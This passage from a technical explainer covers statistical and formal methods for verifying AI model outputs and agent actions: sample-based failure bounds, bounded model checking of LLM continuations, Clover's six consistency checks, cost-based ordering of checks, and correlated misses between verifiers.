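The bound also covers only failures that the examiner can recognise. If the examiner misses a fraction m of them at random, the bound rises from U to U/(1 − m), so 300 clean samples give a bound of about 2% when the examiner misses half the failures. If the examiner works from a specification that omits a requirement, m is 1 for violations of that requirement, and no number of samples can bound their rate.

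Small samples are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates how strongly a result of no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, favours a model with half the failure rate of another. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce that result. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

The formula assumes that the tester fixes n in advance. A tester who instead stops as soon as the results look good will get a bound that is too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that stays valid whenever testing stops. It bounds the chance that the next output fails in a way nobody has seen before, which suits a developer who fixes each kind of failure as it appears. Extensions cover test inputs that differ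 from real use in a known way and a model judge that sometimes mislabels failures.

### Exploring the likely texts

Instead of sampling, a program can follow the model's possible outputs systematically. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, do this for the continuations of a single prompt. PCTL is a logic for stating the probability that something happens over time. Their tool, LLMchecker, has three bounds:

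- α is the share of probability to follow at each step. The tool takes the most likely tokens in order until their probabilities add up to α.
- k is the largest number of tokens to follow at each step, even if they don't reach α.
- L is the number of tokens to generate.

The tool treats each text as a state, linked to its continuations by the language model's probabilities. Any probability left over at a step goes to an end state that the tool doesn't explore. A separate program scores each text, for example by whether it leans towards male or female words, and the model checker Storm computes the probability of reaching a text with a given score.

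The table gives results for the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5. The number of states and the time are for the male query.

| Model | States | Time | Leans male | Leans female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| Genstruct 7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.24% | 0.11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 3.65% | 0.30% |

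In another test, the prompt was the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*. Gemma 7B had a 33% probability of continuing with text very similar to the original, compared with 6% for Gemma 2B.

These probabilities are exact for the part of the tree that the tool explores, but that part can be small. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, the explored texts hold only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, after five steps. They hold even less where the limit of 15 tokens applies first. Mistral's 3.65% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a text that leans male, and the true figure could be much higher. Llama's 0.00% is also a lower bound, so Llama may still write texts that lean female.

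Following more of the probability, or more tokens, quickly becomes impractical. If every text has k continuations, the number of texts up to length L is

1 + k + k² + … + k^L

With k = 15 and L = 5, the tree can contain up to 813,616 texts. The actual trees were smaller because the tool often reached 80% of the probability (α = 0.8) with fewer than 15 tokens. At L = 10, the last step alone could have 577 billion texts. When Gross and colleagues extended one test to ten tokens, they lowered α to 0.6 and k to 3. Even with only two choices per token, a 100-token answer could be any of about 10³⁰ texts.

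Short sequences of agent actions are easier to explore than sequences of tokens, because an agent has fewer kinds of action than a model has tokens. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) counts (d + 1)^K sequences of K tool calls, where d is the number of permitted kinds of call and the added 1 represents all forbidden calls. With ten permitted kinds and eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences, which a computer can enumerate.

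Sampling 300 outputs can cover many prompts and any output length, but it can't rule out failure rates much below 1%. Exploration can find a continuation with a probability of 0.01%, but only for one prompt and over a few tokens.

### Clover

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, combine a formal proof with consistency checks. Clover takes a program's code, a description in ordinary language, and formal annotations (its precondition and postcondition). It compares each pair in both directions, which makes six checks:

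| Check | How Clover makes it |
|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies them |
| Annotations to code | GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations, and software compares its results with the original's on five inputs |
| Description to code | GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and software compares the results in the same way |
| Description to annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the originals |
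| Annotations to description | GPT-4 writes a new description, and a separate GPT-4 call judges whether it matches |
| Code to description | The same, starting from the code |

Clover accepts a program only if all six checks pass. The second check helps expose a postcondition that is too weak. If the postcondition requires only a result of at least 0, as in the earlier example, GPT-4 may write a program that always returns 0. Its results would differ from those of code that finds the largest number.

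Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs, each with four faulty versions that Dafny accepts. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs with one attempt at each check, and 52 with ten attempts, only one of which had to pass. It rejected all 240 faulty versions in both cases. The best single check, from description to annotations, rejected 221 faulty versions with one attempt but only 204 with ten, because repeated attempts also help faulty programs to pass.

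If there were no false acceptances in 240 independent samples, the earlier formula would give an upper bound of 1.2%. But the faulty versions come from only 60 programs, and 60 independent samples would give about 5%. The researchers also introduced the faults deliberately, so neither figure applies directly to the mistakes a model makes on its own.

Of 33 suitable programs from an existing dataset, Clover accepted 24, all of them correct. Six of the nine it rejected had errors that the dataset's creators had missed.

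Most rejections of correct programs happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny code, which newer models do much less often. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working proof annotations for all the Clover programs it was tested on. That task differs from Clover's, but the result suggests that Clover would accept more than 87% of correct programs with a current model.

GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information when it compared two descriptions. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison on Clover's programs, adding 118 contracts that they had reworded without changing the meaning. A contract is a precondition and postcondition together. In their method, one model translates the contract into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. They scored each method by averaging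 the share of faithful contracts it accepted and the share of faulty pairs it rejected. Their method scored 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a model shown the requirement and the contract together, or 88.9% if that model also had a list of harmless rewordings. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of their method scored no higher than a single call that included the requirement, the contract and the list.

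Clover can't detect a mistake that the code, description and annotations all share. Suppose a user wants the largest number by absolute value, so that [−9, 4] gives −9, but the model understands "largest" in the ordinary sense. The three parts will agree with one another and all six checks can pass, so somebody has to compare the description with what the user wanted.

### Running cheap checks first

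Suppose a model has written 1,000 functions, 700 correct and 300 faulty, and that no check rejects a correct function. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Functions | Cost each | Total cost | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the code | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1 | 700 correct, 200 faulty |
| Run the tests | 900 | $0.02 | $18 | 700 correct, 60 faulty |
| Search for a proof | 760 | $3 | $2,280 | 140 correct, 60 faulty |
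| Have a person review it | 200 | $20 | $4,000 | None |

The whole process costs $6,299. Compiling and testing cost $19 and save about $5,500. Without them, the prover would have to try all 1,000 functions and reviewers would have to read 440, for a total of $11,800. The proof search also saves money, even though it fails for 140 correct functions. Without it, reviewers would have to read everything that passed the tests, and the total would be $15,219.

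To put checks in order, divide the cost of each by the share of cases it settles, and start with the lowest result. If check A costs c_A and settles a share r_A, running A before B costs c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B per case. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that A should go first when

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

In the example, the four results are about 1 cent, 13 cents, $4 and $20. The rule assumes that each check settles the same share of cases wherever it comes in the order. That assumption fails if two checks find the same faults, because the second then finds few new ones.

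### Why two checks may fail together

If two checks each miss 10% of faulty functions, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. This holds only if the misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If the second check misses everything that the first one missed, 10% of the faulty functions still get through.

Checks that share a specification can miss the same faults. Suppose that 15 of the 60 faulty functions left after testing satisfy the written postcondition because it omits a requirement. The prover could then prove all 15, and they would be released with the 560 correct functions, so 2.6% of the "proved" functions would be faulty. A second prover, a monitor or more tests based on the same postcondition would not catch them. Tests from another source might. *AxDafny* (2026) treats the specification as trusted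 and checks that the model hasn't altered it. It also runs the verified programs on a separate set of tests from a programming benchmark.

Two checks can also share a model, or information that biases both. When Amster and colleagues let the translating model see the requirement, its translation was more likely to describe what the contract should have guaranteed, and the comparison caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs. Even without such sharing, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that translating a text into another language and back isn't always a reliable test of the first translation.

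A tester can bound how often two checks miss the same faulty output without assuming that their misses are independent. Suppose each check catches all 300 faulty outputs in its own random sample. If a fraction q of faulty outputs get past both, each check must miss at least q of them, so the probability of 600 catches in a row is at most (1 − q)^600. This limit is 5% when q is about 0.5%, which makes 0.5% the upper bound on q at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two separate bounds of 1% would give 0.01%, which is 50 times lower. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a general form of this bound for systems with many components. The most direct test is to run both checks on the same faulty outputs and count how many get past both.

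### Five goals that no agent check meets at once

Dantas and colleagues conclude from 38 studies that no existing approach for agents is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements, and harmless to the agent's usefulness. Each approach falls short somewhere:

- Runtime monitors are the most practical, but they see only one step or a few steps ahead. Of the six enforcement systems that the survey compares, only one gives its delay in milliseconds.
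- Static analysis, which examines a workflow before it runs, can check 5,000 steps in under a second, but it can't cover plans that the agent makes later.
- Model checking can express richer rules about sequences, but existing systems handle only 5 to 30 actions.
- Theorem proving gives the strongest assurance, but so far only for agents that act by writing code.
- Judgement by another model scales well and needs no formal rules, but it isn't sound.

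Every approach that relies on formal rules also inherits any mistakes made in translating them.

Combining approaches can make up for some of these weaknesses. Dantas and colleagues suggest using probabilistic monitors for early warnings, and blocking only violations that are severe and nearly certain.

Their conclusion describes the studies they examined and doesn't prove that such an approach is impossible. They repeated their May search in September 2026 and found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for every program, but many agents work with a small set of tools and rules, for which a checker can be both.
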